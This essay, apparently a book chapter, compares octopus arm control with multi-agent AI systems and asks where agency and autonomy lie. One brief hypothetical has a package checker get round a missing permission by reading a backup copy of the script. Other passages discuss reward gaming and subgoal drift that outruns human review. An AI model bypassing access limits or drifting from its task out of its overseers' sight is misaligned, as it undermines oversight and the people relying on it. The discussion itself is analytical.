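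Studies of octopuses with brain damage indicate that fetching food requires higher brain areas both to plan the movement and to carry it out, as Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2015) note in *Octopus arm movements under constrained conditions*. A severed arm that extends when stimulated is therefore not evidence that an arm could fetch food without a brain.

Richter and colleagues also tested how flexible these movements are by putting six octopuses in a transparent box with one small hole, through which each animal had to reach a target and bring back food. All six managed it without needing time to adjust. Of 286 successful reaches, 148 were direct and took 2.4 seconds on average, while 138 involved waving the arm and took 12.4 seconds. Direct attempts succeeded 87% of the time and waving only 28%, so an animal that learned from experience should have shifted towards direct reaches. Only one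 of the six did, and another shifted towards waving.

The octopuses' fetching movements also changed: in 382 fetches, they never formed the usual full set of joints outside the box, and mostly pulled the arm straight back through the hole. Richter and colleagues conclude that the animals were switching between movements they already had, perhaps at random, with no clear sign of learning.

### Guiding one arm by sight

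The arms handle so much themselves that it is unclear whether the brain can direct a single one. Researchers who stimulated the octopus's highest motor centres made several arms perform the same movement at once, but couldn't get a particular arm to move alone. The brain also seems to lack the point-by-point map of the body that vertebrate brains have. The zoologist Martin Wells had earlier argued that octopuses had no mechanism for combining all the information needed to locate a single arm.

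Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) built a maze to test whether an octopus can use sight to guide one arm (*Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*). The octopus had to put one arm into a tube and guide it to whichever of three compartments had a visual mark. The arm had to leave the water to get there, so it couldn't follow the taste of the food. Six of the seven octopuses learned the task, though none in fewer than 60 trials, according to *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), a NeuroDojo blog post about the study. When the researchers blacked out the maze, the trained animals did no better than chance.

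This shows that information from the eyes can determine where a single arm goes. It doesn't show whether the brain was also using information from the arm, because an octopus might have steered by watching its arm through the walls. A follow-up, *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020), ruled out that possibility by using opaque, Y-shaped mazes.

In one version, each octopus had to learn whether to send an arm left or right. In the other, it had to learn whether the rough or the smooth branch led to food, and the correct texture could be on either side. Five of the six octopuses that attempted each version learned it, according to *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

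The most informative result was that the trained octopuses later succeeded with arms that had not been in the maze before. Gutnick sums this up by saying that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms". If each arm had been learning for itself, a new arm would have had to start from scratch, so the learning must have taken place somewhere that all the arms could draw on, presumably the brain.

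### One mind or several?

*The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (Carls-Diamante, 2017) argues from this anatomy that if octopuses are conscious, their consciousness may not be unified. The parts of the nervous system work largely independently and exchange little information, and the arms do much of the sensing and motor control that a vertebrate's brain would do. *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022), a review of research on octopuses and their relatives, calls this picture a "community of minds".

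Carls-Diamante suggests in a later paper that each arm might even have a simple consciousness of its own. The argument draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that sensing and acting mark the boundaries of a mind, since an arm does both. In an intact animal, the eight arms' fields of experience might merge into one and separate only when an arm is severed. Carls-Diamante calls the proposal largely speculative and acknowledges growing evidence that an intact octopus has a single field.

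The case assumes that consciousness has the same structure as the nervous system. Van Woerkum (2019) rejects this in *Distributed Nervous System, Disunified Consciousness?*, arguing that we can't directly infer how experience is organised from the layout of the nerves, and that we first need to explain how the whole animal brings its senses and movements together as it deals with its surroundings. The published version (2020) adds that the argument takes "unity" for granted, though the word's meaning is far from clear.

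This objection is sound, and it applies to cognition as well as consciousness. Eight large clusters of neurons could be eight separate systems or parts of one system that does its processing in eight places. A wiring diagram alone isn't enough to tell which. The maze results help because they show that information from one arm changes what the animal later does with another.

*The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Unity* (Mather, 2021) describes difficulties for the view that octopus consciousness is unified: the two sides of the brain do different things, the arms control much of their own behaviour, and the senses can compete with one another. Mather's later paper, *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Valence* (2022), still lists "neural unity" among the features that octopuses may have. An octopus that learns a task using one eye can later do it with the other, though less accurately, so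 this kind of unity comes in degrees.

In Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010), Godfrey-Smith said there was some observational evidence that an octopus's arms have something like minds of their own, but that the question was controversial. His later work treats the octopus as a coherent agent. The two claims are compatible if the brain controls what the animal does and leaves much of the detail to the arms. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (2022) describes a similar division, in which the brain broadcasts a general programme and circuits in the arms determine exactly where and how to carry it out.

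That paper also compares the arms to the vertebrate spinal cord, which can produce rhythmic walking movements and pull a limb away from danger with little or no help from the brain. We don't usually consider a person's spinal cord a second agent. An octopus arm does more than a spinal cord, but in both cases, carrying out movements with little help from the brain is weak evidence of a separate mind.

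### From octopus arms to AI systems

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, uses the arm to argue that current AI systems aren't agents. The target is an influential account that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders published in 2004. As Figà-Talamanca presents it, a technology is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: it affects its surroundings and they affect it.
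- Autonomy: it can act on its own initiative, and doesn't only react to events.
- Adaptivity: it learns from past interactions and adjusts its behaviour to do better.

A self-driving car's navigation system might qualify as autonomous. When it receives data about an obstacle, it changes the route without the driver's input to complete its task more effectively. It doesn't need consciousness or free will to do this.

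Figà-Talamanca's argument runs as follows:

1. If the three conditions are enough for agency, anything that meets them is an agent.
2. An octopus arm meets them. It senses and handles objects, it moves without detailed instructions from the brain, and it adjusts stored patterns of movement to the task.
3. We can make sense of what an arm does as an action only by referring to the whole animal. If a severed arm made exactly the movement that an attached arm makes when fetching food, we couldn't say whether it was fetching, inspecting or just twitching.
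4. The arm is therefore not an agent. It lacks functional unity, which means both generating goals and pursuing them.
5. So the three conditions aren't enough for agency.
6. AI systems are in the same position as the arm. A navigation system is "driving" only because a person has decided to go somewhere.
7. So AI systems that meet the three conditions aren't agents on their own.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Figà-Talamanca cites experiments by Richter and colleagues as evidence of adaptivity, but those researchers found no clear learning and infer that the movements are innate. Octopuses did learn in the opaque mazes, but the learning carried over to arms that had never been in the maze. The evidence for autonomy is also mixed, since the severed arms in Rowell's experiments were responding to touches and needles. Some octopuses do shed arms that keep moving for a long time,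 which distracts predators, but continued movement shows only modest initiative.

If an arm doesn't adapt in the required sense, it isn't a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders. We could repair the argument by imagining an arm that did learn, but it's harder to be confident that such an arm wouldn't be an agent. If it kept getting better at bringing food to a particular spot, and found new ways to do it when something was in the way, we would have a reason to say it was fetching even if we had never seen an octopus.

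This also points to a problem with the third premise. Figà-Talamanca says the difficulty lies in how we interpret the arm, not in its internal properties. But a movement may have a purpose even if we can't tell what it is. We could vary the circumstances and see which result the arm keeps producing, much as the experimenter moves the mouse's cheese in the causal test for agency.

Figà-Talamanca considers the related objection that sailors on a ship are agents, even though we fully understand what each one is doing only in light of the whole voyage. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can see that a sailor is acting on purpose even when we look at that sailor alone. We can't see this in a compass, and Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are like the compass in this respect.

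That is doubtful for current language models. Suppose we find a package checker running and don't know who started it. It tries to open an installation script but lacks permission, so it looks for another copy, finds one in a backup folder and reads that. Its behaviour makes sense in isolation, as the sailor's does, because we can tell that it is trying to read the script even if we don't know who wanted the result or why.

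The requirement that an agent generate its own goals better supports the conclusion. By this standard, even an octopus's brain is not an agent, because it may generate goals but needs the rest of the animal to pursue them. A package checker isn't one either, because its goal comes from its instructions. But this requirement concerns autonomy in ends, so the argument doesn't rule out functional agency.

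Figà-Talamanca would prefer to call AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is something in the environment that people use to help them think or act, such as pen and paper. AI systems are responsive because they change their behaviour without further input, and contested because it may be unclear whose action they are carrying out. A social media site's recommender system, for example, finds posts for the user and gathers data for the company. This is a useful point about ownership, but a system could work for two parties and still be an agent, as some human employees do.

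Figà-Talamanca also allows that designers might coordinate several AI systems so closely that they formed a functional unity, as an octopus's brain and arms do. The group, rather than any one system, would then be the agent. But coordination wouldn't be enough by the chapter's definition, because a perfectly coordinated team might still get all its goals from a person.

Subagents also depend on their team much less than arms depend on an octopus. A severed arm can't feed itself and stops responding within hours. A developer can move a subagent that checks work to another team, or have it work alone, and it may do the job just as well. The analogy works best for parts that do nothing useful by themselves, such as a module that only converts one signal into another.

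### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks built a robot almost entirely from parts like that. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed a sensing system to build a model of the world, a planning system to decide what to do and an execution system to carry out the plan. If any of the three was missing, the robot couldn't run.

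In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the second makes the robot wander, and the third makes it explore. Brooks planned further layers for building maps, noticing changes and reasoning about objects, but had finished only the first two layers and part of the third. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and all of them run at the same time.

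The layers work like this:

1. The obstacle layer turns readings from twelve sonar sensors into a map of nearby objects. One module treats each object as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the forces together. If the total is large enough, another module moves the robot away. A separate module stops the robot if something is directly ahead.
2. The wandering layer picks a new direction every ten seconds or so. It combines this with the push from nearby obstacles and sends the result to the motors, where it replaces the obstacle layer's own command for a fixed time.
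3. The exploring layer looks for a corridor of free space and sends directions for following it. These replace the random directions from the wandering layer, but the robot still steers round obstacles on the way.

Brooks uses the term "suppression" for this replacement of one signal by another. A module can also inhibit another module, which blocks its output without replacing it. The wiring determines which signals take effect, so no module compares the options and chooses between them. If a higher layer sends nothing, the lower layer's command gets through and the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

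The robot does some planning without a central planner. A module in its exploring layer works out directions towards a goal, but this module doesn't control everything else, and the robot can wander and avoid obstacles without it.

Brooks tested the robot for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. With only the lowest layer running, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. It never hit anything, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". With all three layers running, it headed for the most distant point in the room and detoured around people who walked in front of it.

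Its most lifelike behaviour came from a sensor error that sometimes made the robot pick a goal on the far side of a wall. As it approached, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, and it stopped. After a few seconds it began looking for somewhere else to go, because one module started a new search whenever the robot had been idle that long, whatever the reason. An observer might wrongly think that the robot had realised it couldn't get through, given up and chosen a new goal. Brooks makes the general point that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and that observers may read the complexity into the machine.

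Brooks also describes the control system as "a system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world". "Agents" is a generous term for the modules, since none built by then had needed more than sixteen internal states. The robot as a whole fits the term better, because it can reach a distant point by an unplanned route, which no module could do alone.

But even the whole robot falls short of functional agency. Suppose someone reversed the steering, so that a command to turn away from a wall turned the robot towards it. The module that watches for objects ahead would probably stop the robot in time, but the robot would never learn to send the opposite command. It would fail to adapt for the same reason as the fixed vote. Brooks noticed that the robot tended to overshoot and suggested using the overshoot to adjust some of its settings, but the robot didn't yet do so.

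### Part, whole or maker

Whether an octopus arm is autonomous depends on the kind of autonomy. A severed arm has operational independence for a few hours. An attached arm has some autonomy in means, because it controls details such as where to bend, though the brain has usually selected the movement. Learning which branch of a maze leads to food requires the whole animal. So does having a reason to want food, because eating keeps the octopus alive and an arm can't survive on its own. Therefore only the whole octopus meets the requirement that norms arise from the system itself.

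Evolution deserves some of the credit. If the arm's movements are innate, then evolution produced the method by which two waves place the elbow, just as a designer produced the thermostat's rule. Had octopus arms worked differently, evolution would presumably have produced different rules. But the octopuses in the opaque plastic mazes used their evolved ability to learn on a problem that their ancestors had never faced.

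Brooks's robot ran without human involvement and found its own way round obstacles, so the whole robot had operational independence and a little autonomy in means. However, Brooks set its goals and priorities. He also debugged the lowest layer thoroughly and then never altered it, so any improvement in how the robot avoided obstacles came from Brooks and the robot together, and stopped when the debugging ended.

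An octopus and a layered robot both have a fixed set of parts that do much of their work locally, so these features don't explain why the octopus is so much more autonomous. Unlike the robot, the octopus can use what happened to one arm to change what it does next with any of them. Learning a maze must change something inside the octopus, even though its eight arms and the connections between them stay in place. A fixed team of AI agents with a lead could do something similar if the lead used one checker's report to decide what to ask the other checkers.

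## Autonomy through creating subagents and integrating their work

A lead agent can create a subagent when a task seems to need one, write instructions for that task alone, and discard the subagent afterwards. How much autonomy this gives the lead depends on how much of the arrangement it actually chooses and on what it does with the subagents' reports.

### How a lead makes a subagent and uses its report

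*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose lead agent has only two actions. Delegate starts a subagent, and Finish ends the task with an answer. The lead can't open a file, run a command or search the web itself. It creates each subagent by specifying an instruction (I), context (C), tools (T) and a model (M), so a subagent is represented as Φ = (I, C, T, M).

Suppose a lead like this has to check the forty-file package. One round of delegation might go as follows:

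1. Decide whether to delegate. The lead has the company's request and a list of the files. It could give a verdict immediately, but it decides that something should read the installation script first.
2. Write the instruction, including what would count as success. For example, the subagent should list every outside address that the script contacts, with line numbers.
3. Choose the context. The subagent sees only what the lead passes on. The lead might tell it what the package is supposed to do, but leave out an earlier checker's suspicions so that the second opinion is independent.
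4. Choose the tools. This subagent may read files but not run them.
5. Choose the model. A cheap one can list addresses, while deliberately obscure code may need a stronger one.
6. Run the subagent. It works alone and sends back a short summary, any files or references it has produced, and error messages if something went wrong.
7. Read the result and compare it with the instruction and with earlier reports.
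8. Accept the report, query it, reject it or have the work done again.

The lead has no special action for the last step. To query a report, it has to create another subagent and put the report and the question in that subagent's context. This makes the lead's judgement hard to observe. If it finishes after two reports, it may have checked them against each other or just pasted them together, and the list of actions would be the same either way.

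The lead controls what information each subagent gets, but it also depends heavily on what they report back. If a summary leaves out the one suspicious line in the script, the lead can't inspect the script itself to find it. It would need some reason to send a second subagent to look.

Ruan and colleagues contrast their design with two older ones. In one, subagents are only separate workspaces that keep the lead agent's context from filling up. In the other, people design a set of specialists beforehand, such as a tester and a reviewer, and the lead agent decides when to call them but can't create new kinds.

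The extra freedom seems to help some models more than others. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved on the first try 52.9% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while the best of the four rival systems solved 34.3%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, AOrchestra solved 76% of a set of software repairs, while one rival solved 84%.

Developers often make the fifth choice themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two pairings that Anthropic recommends. In the first, its large model Claude Fable 5 plans and the smaller Sonnet 5 does the work, which gave 96% of Fable 5's performance on a web research test at 46% of the cost. In the second, Sonnet 5 does the work and calls Fable 5 for advice about once per task. Here the less capable model leads, so we can't identify the lead by looking for the strongest model.

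### Teaching a model to delegate

Developers can write rules for delegation or train a model to delegate. Anthropic wrote rules for the research system it built in 2025. According to LeMagIT's *Déployer un système multiagent*, a simple factual search called for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison called for two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research could take more than ten subagents. Without these rules, the agents tended to use elaborate methods for simple requests, which was expensive because a multi-agent system could use fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* adds that the lead agent had to give clear goals and limits, or the subagents would duplicate one another's work.

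Ruan and colleagues tried two kinds of learning. The first was imitation. They collected runs in which an expert had delegated well and adjusted the lead's weights to make the expert's choices more likely. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

Σ log p_θ(a* | s)

where s is the situation at some step and a* is what the expert did there. This raised the score on GAIA, a test of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, by 11.5 percentage points. The second method left the weights alone. Another model read records of the lead's runs, including their success and cost, and edited the lead's instructions over several rounds. This added 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

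Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, went further and let a model learn from its own attempts at organising. In their system, AsyncThink, one model acts as both the organiser and its workers. The organiser has four actions. Think continues its own reasoning, Fork gives a worker a question, Join collects the worker's answer, and Answer ends the task. The organiser can keep thinking while the workers run, and it pauses only if it tries to collect an answer that isn't ready.

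An organiser of this kind chooses less about each worker than AOrchestra's lead does. It writes the question, but every worker is the same model and there are no tools to assign. It has more control over timing. Without being told which to do, it can reason step by step like an ordinary model by never forking, get several independent attempts at the whole problem by sending the original question to every worker, or do something in between.

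In the first of two training stages, the model learns the format from examples written by an older model, GPT-4o. When several workers were available, GPT-4o mostly either ran them one at a time or started them all and then collected all the answers. To show the new model more variety, Chi and colleagues drew random sequences of actions and had GPT-4o write examples that followed them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. A run with a format error, such as a request for the answer to a question that the organiser never asked, gets a fixed penalty. Any other run gets the reward

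R = R_A + λR_η

R_A is for correct answers. R_η is for keeping workers busy at the same time, and λ sets how much that matters. If η is the average number of active workers, c is the number of agents that can run at once (the organiser plus its workers), and τ is a threshold, then

R_η = min(η/c, τ) / τ

For example, suppose four agents can run at once, and two workers are active for 60 of a run's 100 steps. Then η is 1.2 and η/c is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, R_η is 0.6. The reward stops growing at the threshold because the model might otherwise concentrate on keeping workers busy, which is usually easier than being right. The organiser and its workers get credit from the same total, so a worker gains nothing by doing well at the organiser's expense.

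The trained model was more accurate on mathematical problems than a system that ran independent attempts in parallel, and it took 28% less time, as measured by the longest chain of steps. A model trained only on number puzzles could also organise its work on kinds of problems it hadn't seen.

Forking several questions at once is faster, but the organiser has to write them all before it has read any of the answers. The reward for concurrency encourages it to work this way. AOrchestra's lead instead creates one subagent at a time, so each choice can take account of every earlier report.

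### A thousand agents at work

These experiments involve small teams, but Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a November 2026 model that can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents" and run loosely specified engineering work for days.

TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype, and that over 1,000 agents then wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result is an operating system that boots on a laptop. It has its own kernel (the core program that controls the machine), windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) says that the only human contribution was setting the task, and that Anthropic had not yet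 released the code or an installable copy.

That is a lot of operational independence, and building a kernel from a loose request must have taken a lot of autonomy in means. But the reports don't explain how the lead agent divided the work, whether it decided how many subagents to use, or what it did when a subagent's work was bad.

Anthropic has explained more about another project, in which agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A team of Claude agents first did this in eleven days, using a platform built for the purpose. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new team repeated the work without the platform or a researcher directing the agents. The new team took 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

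The team had one lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from the earlier run. Each agent had its own isolated computer without internet access, and they all shared a code repository and an empty database. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, but did not tell it how. During the run, the lead got 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged it to keep going.

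Anthropic chose to have 999 helpers and gave them all the same tools, so the lead didn't create them. The lead did organise them, as the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for assigning jobs, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then put 16 or 17 helpers on each statement.

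After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and the helpers considered 47 of the others too hard for the time allowed. The lead set those 47 aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team went back to the hard ones, the helpers gradually began to write their own subtasks and take them on without waiting for orders.

The hardest was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. Once nearly everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and completed it after 28.4 hours.

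The lead's beliefs explain why 750 helpers were working on Langlands–Tunnell, but probably not why a particular subtask existed nine levels down, which would depend on what some helper had run into at level eight. By its last hours, the team was therefore more than a group with a spokesman, and some of its autonomy in means belonged to the team as a whole.

### When creating a subagent is a deliberate choice

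A program can start a thousand agents without choosing anything. Creation is deliberate if it meets three conditions:

- It depends on the task. Which subagents the lead creates should reflect what the work is like, and not only how much of it there is.
- It could have gone otherwise. The lead must have had other options, including creating nothing, and must have been ready to take one of them if it had judged the task differently.
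- The lead revises it on evidence. A report can lead it to create a subagent it hadn't planned, or to drop one it had.

The scripted spawner barely meets the first condition and fails the others. Having the program choose the number of checkers at random wouldn't help. The number could then easily have been different, but not because of any judgement about the package.

The lead's first assignment of helpers in the Fermat project was also close to formulaic. Dividing 999 helpers equally among 60 statements gives 16.65 each, and a one-line program would have done the same. The reassignment after 27 minutes is much better evidence of deliberate choice, because the lead replaced its own plan based on what it had learned from the helpers about which statements were hard.

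A lead that follows written rules is harder to classify. In Anthropic's 2025 system, people had decided how many subagents a comparison needs, but the lead still had to recognise that a question was a comparison and decide what each subagent should investigate. In Cursor's coding swarm, people fixed the roles. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* explains that planner agents split a goal into smaller and smaller tasks and leave all the coding to worker agents, which do no planning. The planners still keep changing the tree of tasks as the work goes on.

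| System | What people fixed | What the models choose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 research system | Rough numbers of subagents for each kind of question | What kind of question it is, and what each subagent looks into |
| Cursor's swarm | Two roles, and the model that fills each | How to split the goal into tasks |
| AsyncThink | The number of workers, and one model for all of them | Whether to fork, what to ask, and when to collect the answer |
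| AOrchestra | The available tools and models | The instruction, context, tools and model for each subagent |
| The Fermat team | 999 helpers with the same tools | Who works on what, and how they share results |

None of these lead agents controls everything about its team, so the deliberate creation of subagents is a matter of degree. The table also can't show whether a model uses the freedom it has. AsyncThink could meet all three conditions, but its training rewarded it for keeping workers busy, and it might have learned to fork regardless of the problem. We could test this with problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, because an organiser that based its decision on the problem would mostly stop forking.

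Choosing not to create subagents can be as deliberate as choosing to create them. A lead agent that reads the list of files, sees that only the installation script matters and examines that script itself has made the same kind of decision as one that starts forty subagents to check files.

### What separates integration from aggregation

Creating subagents well helps little if the system combines their work badly, but a fixed rule for combining work can be very reliable. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. MAKER gives each step to several small agents and accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes.

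The mathematics shows why this works. Suppose each agent is right with probability p, there is only one wrong answer to choose, and the agents make their mistakes independently. The right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.8 and k is 3, this is about 98.5%, which would still leave about 15,000 errors in a million steps. If k is 15, the chance of getting all million steps right is about 99.9%. The individual agents are no more accurate than before, and no part of the system has to understand their answers.

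MAKER also throws out answers that show signs of confusion, such as being far too long. This rule depends only on the form of an answer, so applying it still isn't integration.

We can test whether a system integrates reports by keeping every checker's verdict the same and changing the reasons. Suppose three checkers review a software package, and two say "safe" and one says "unsafe". In one version, the third checker cites a line of code that sends passwords to an outside server. In the other, it objects to the spelling in the documentation. A vote gives the same result both times, even if it weights checkers by their past accuracy. A lead agent that integrates the reports should refuse the package in the first version, or at least have someone look at the line, and probably install it in the second. A lead that sides with the majority both times is only aggregating, even if its designers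 meant it to integrate.

The records of the earlier Fermat run contain good examples of integration. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent is working on a step about certain functions when another points out a mistake in its plan. The first agent works through the objection, agrees and drops the approach, but notes that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. It separated the bad argument from the statement, which a vote recording the agents' disagreement couldn't have done.

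In another case, an agent had estimated that a result would take days. A second agent read the proposed proof and saw that it relied on a theorem the project expected to take months. The second agent looked for a shortcut but found one only for a special case. These agents were checking one another's work, which shows that a system can integrate reports without sending every judgement through a lead.

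Lean, by contrast, checked each proof by fixed rules, and no argument from an agent could change the result. This made the finished proof trustworthy, but Lean's check doesn't show whether a statement is worth proving, or which statement to try instead when a proof fails. Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. This integration work caught several false statements early and saved the team wasted effort.

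When a system creates tasks faster than it integrates the results, its agents can duplicate each other's work. In Cursor's swarm, two planners sometimes built the same idea in different places and in different ways, without knowing about each other. Cursor had the agents record decisions in shared documents and brought in a neutral agent to resolve conflicting edits. It also tried giving reviewers different material. One read the worker's whole record, another only the output, and a third only the codebase. None of them caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

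Integration can also improve a system whose parts never change. Suppose a language model replaced the wiring that sets priorities between the layers of Brooks's robot, and read each layer's output. When the robot stopped in front of a wall, the model could detect that the exploring layer was steering the robot forward, that the obstacle layer was pushing it back and that the robot had not moved for several seconds. It could conclude that the goal was on the other side of the wall, reject that goal and take a new sensor reading. The original robot also looks for a new goal, but only because a timer has run out. The new version would have more autonomy in means with the same layers. It would still be sensible to keep the emergency stop wired in, because the model would take time to respond and could be wrong.

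A lead agent that judges reports by their content, rather than just counting their verdicts, can be persuaded by a mistaken report. For example, two checkers might correctly write only "safe" while a third gives a long, confident and mistaken account of a danger. A majority vote would go with the first two, but a lead might believe the third. Anyone who can influence what a report says can also try to persuade the lead, whereas a vote takes only the verdict into account.

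### Does setting a subgoal create a new goal?

So far, creating subagents and integrating their work has added only autonomy in means. Miehling and colleagues suggest that it can also add some autonomy in goals. They say that if one agent in a pair breaks up the original task and assigns a subgoal to the other, the pair has some autonomy in its goals simply because the first agent has defined a goal for the second. This autonomy goes beyond the freedom that each agent has in solving its own problem.

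However, a subgoal is an end for the subagent but only a means for the system as a whole. If the deciding lead tells a checker to trace a server's address, that is the checker's whole task, but the system uses the address only to help determine whether the package is safe. Assigning the subgoal gives the system no new purpose, just as giving a friend half of a shopping list sets the friend a goal without giving the two people a new purpose together.

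A single model can also set itself subgoals, for example by writing a list of things to check. It's hard to see how giving one of those items to a second instance could change whose goal it is. If delegating were enough for autonomy in ends, a developer could produce that autonomy just by dividing one agent's list between two.

As in the causal test for agency, we can check by making the result useless and seeing whether the system still pursues it. Suppose the company withdraws the package while the checker is tracing the address. If the lead cancels the work, the address was only a means. If the lead learns that the package no longer matters but keeps ordering traces of the server, that would be some evidence that it has a goal nobody gave it.

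The Fermat agents mostly seem to have treated their subgoals as means to an end. One agent was trying to show that an operator was compact, then found that the result it was working on didn't need this but another part of the proof did. The subgoal's value to that agent depended on which other parts of the proof relied on it.

Miehling and colleagues argue more convincingly that the original task constrains each subgoal less as the chain of subgoals grows. Suppose each instruction keeps the purpose of the one above it 95% of the time, and nothing corrects the rest. After ten levels, the depth of the Langlands–Tunnell tree, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the subgoals would still serve the original purpose. Lean would reject a finished proof with a gap in it, so drift in that project would mostly waste effort. A team of agents that sends emails or changes live databases has no such check, and a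 subagent may act on a misguided subgoal before anyone notices.

But drifting away from a goal isn't the same as setting one. If a message gets garbled as it passes through ten people, the last person may do something none of the others wanted, but we wouldn't say the group had chosen a new aim. To have autonomy in ends, the system would have to recognise that the subgoal no longer served the original task and keep it anyway. Most drift would fail this test, because a lead agent that learned of the mistake would correct it.

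Long chains of delegation are dangerous even without autonomy in ends. Miehling and colleagues point out that people can't review every subgoal at the speed these systems work, and that assigning the review to another agent raises the same problem again. When integrating the work, a lead agent can catch some of the drift by comparing each report with the original request, but it must keep track of that request and can only correct what the reports reveal.

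## Experiments on which part steers the system

A team's behaviour may come from its lead, its subagents or the messages they exchange. Researchers can find out which by changing one part, leaving the rest alone and comparing the results. Most experiments of this kind record how often the team succeeds, which is a rather indirect measure of what steers it.

### Stronger leads and stronger subagents

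Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the size of the lead and the subagents separately. They used Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, or weights. Each team had a lead and three subagents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The subagents couldn't talk to one another, and only the lead could read the shared record of earlier results. The teams answered 165 questions from GAIA. With a lead of 8 billion parameters, they got these scores:

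| | Subagents of 1.7 billion | Subagents of 8 billion | Subagents of 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead acts without reasoning first | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Lead reasons first | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

When the lead agent reasoned first, making the subagents almost twenty times larger added one correct answer out of 165. Without that reasoning, the same change added nine. Using a lead agent with 32 billion parameters brought only moderate further gains.

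Removing the web searcher, however, cut the score from 23.0% to 13.3%. The team needed a web searcher, but almost any model could fill that role. We would expect this if the subagents worked much like tools. A single 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned first and used the tools itself scored 21.8%, only two questions behind the team.

So the lead's planning probably affected these teams' performance the most. But the experimental design made this result likely, because each subagent responded once to each request and had few decisions to make. The models also came from one family and are far weaker than today's best. Nothing changed partway through a task, so the scores don't show whether the lead or the team could adapt.

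Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, got the opposite result when they mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research:

| Models | Strong lead, weak subagents | Weak lead, strong subagents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

With 100 tasks, gaps this small could easily be chance for any one pair, though all three point the same way. A team made up entirely of GPT-5 scored 34%, so weakening either the lead or the subagents did far more damage than the choice between them. (For Claude, the paper gives both 32% and 43% as the score of the all-strong team, so we can't tell whether mixing helped or hurt.)

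The findings may disagree because the subagents had more freedom in the study by Kim and colleagues, where they could take several steps of their own in each round of work. Their abilities therefore had more chance to affect the result. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

### The same models with different links

The mixed teams were a small part of that study. Its main experiment compared 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from three companies and giving every structure the same computing budget. The structures were:

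- Single: one agent works alone.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate as peers.
- Hybrid: a lead assigns the work, and the agents can also talk to one another.

Centralised teams succeeded more often than single agents on financial analysis (63% against 35%) but less often on crafting tasks in the game Minecraft (28% against 57%). The financial questions split into parts that agents could research at the same time. Crafting is a sequence of steps. In one example, the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, though only the crafting needed an agent. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

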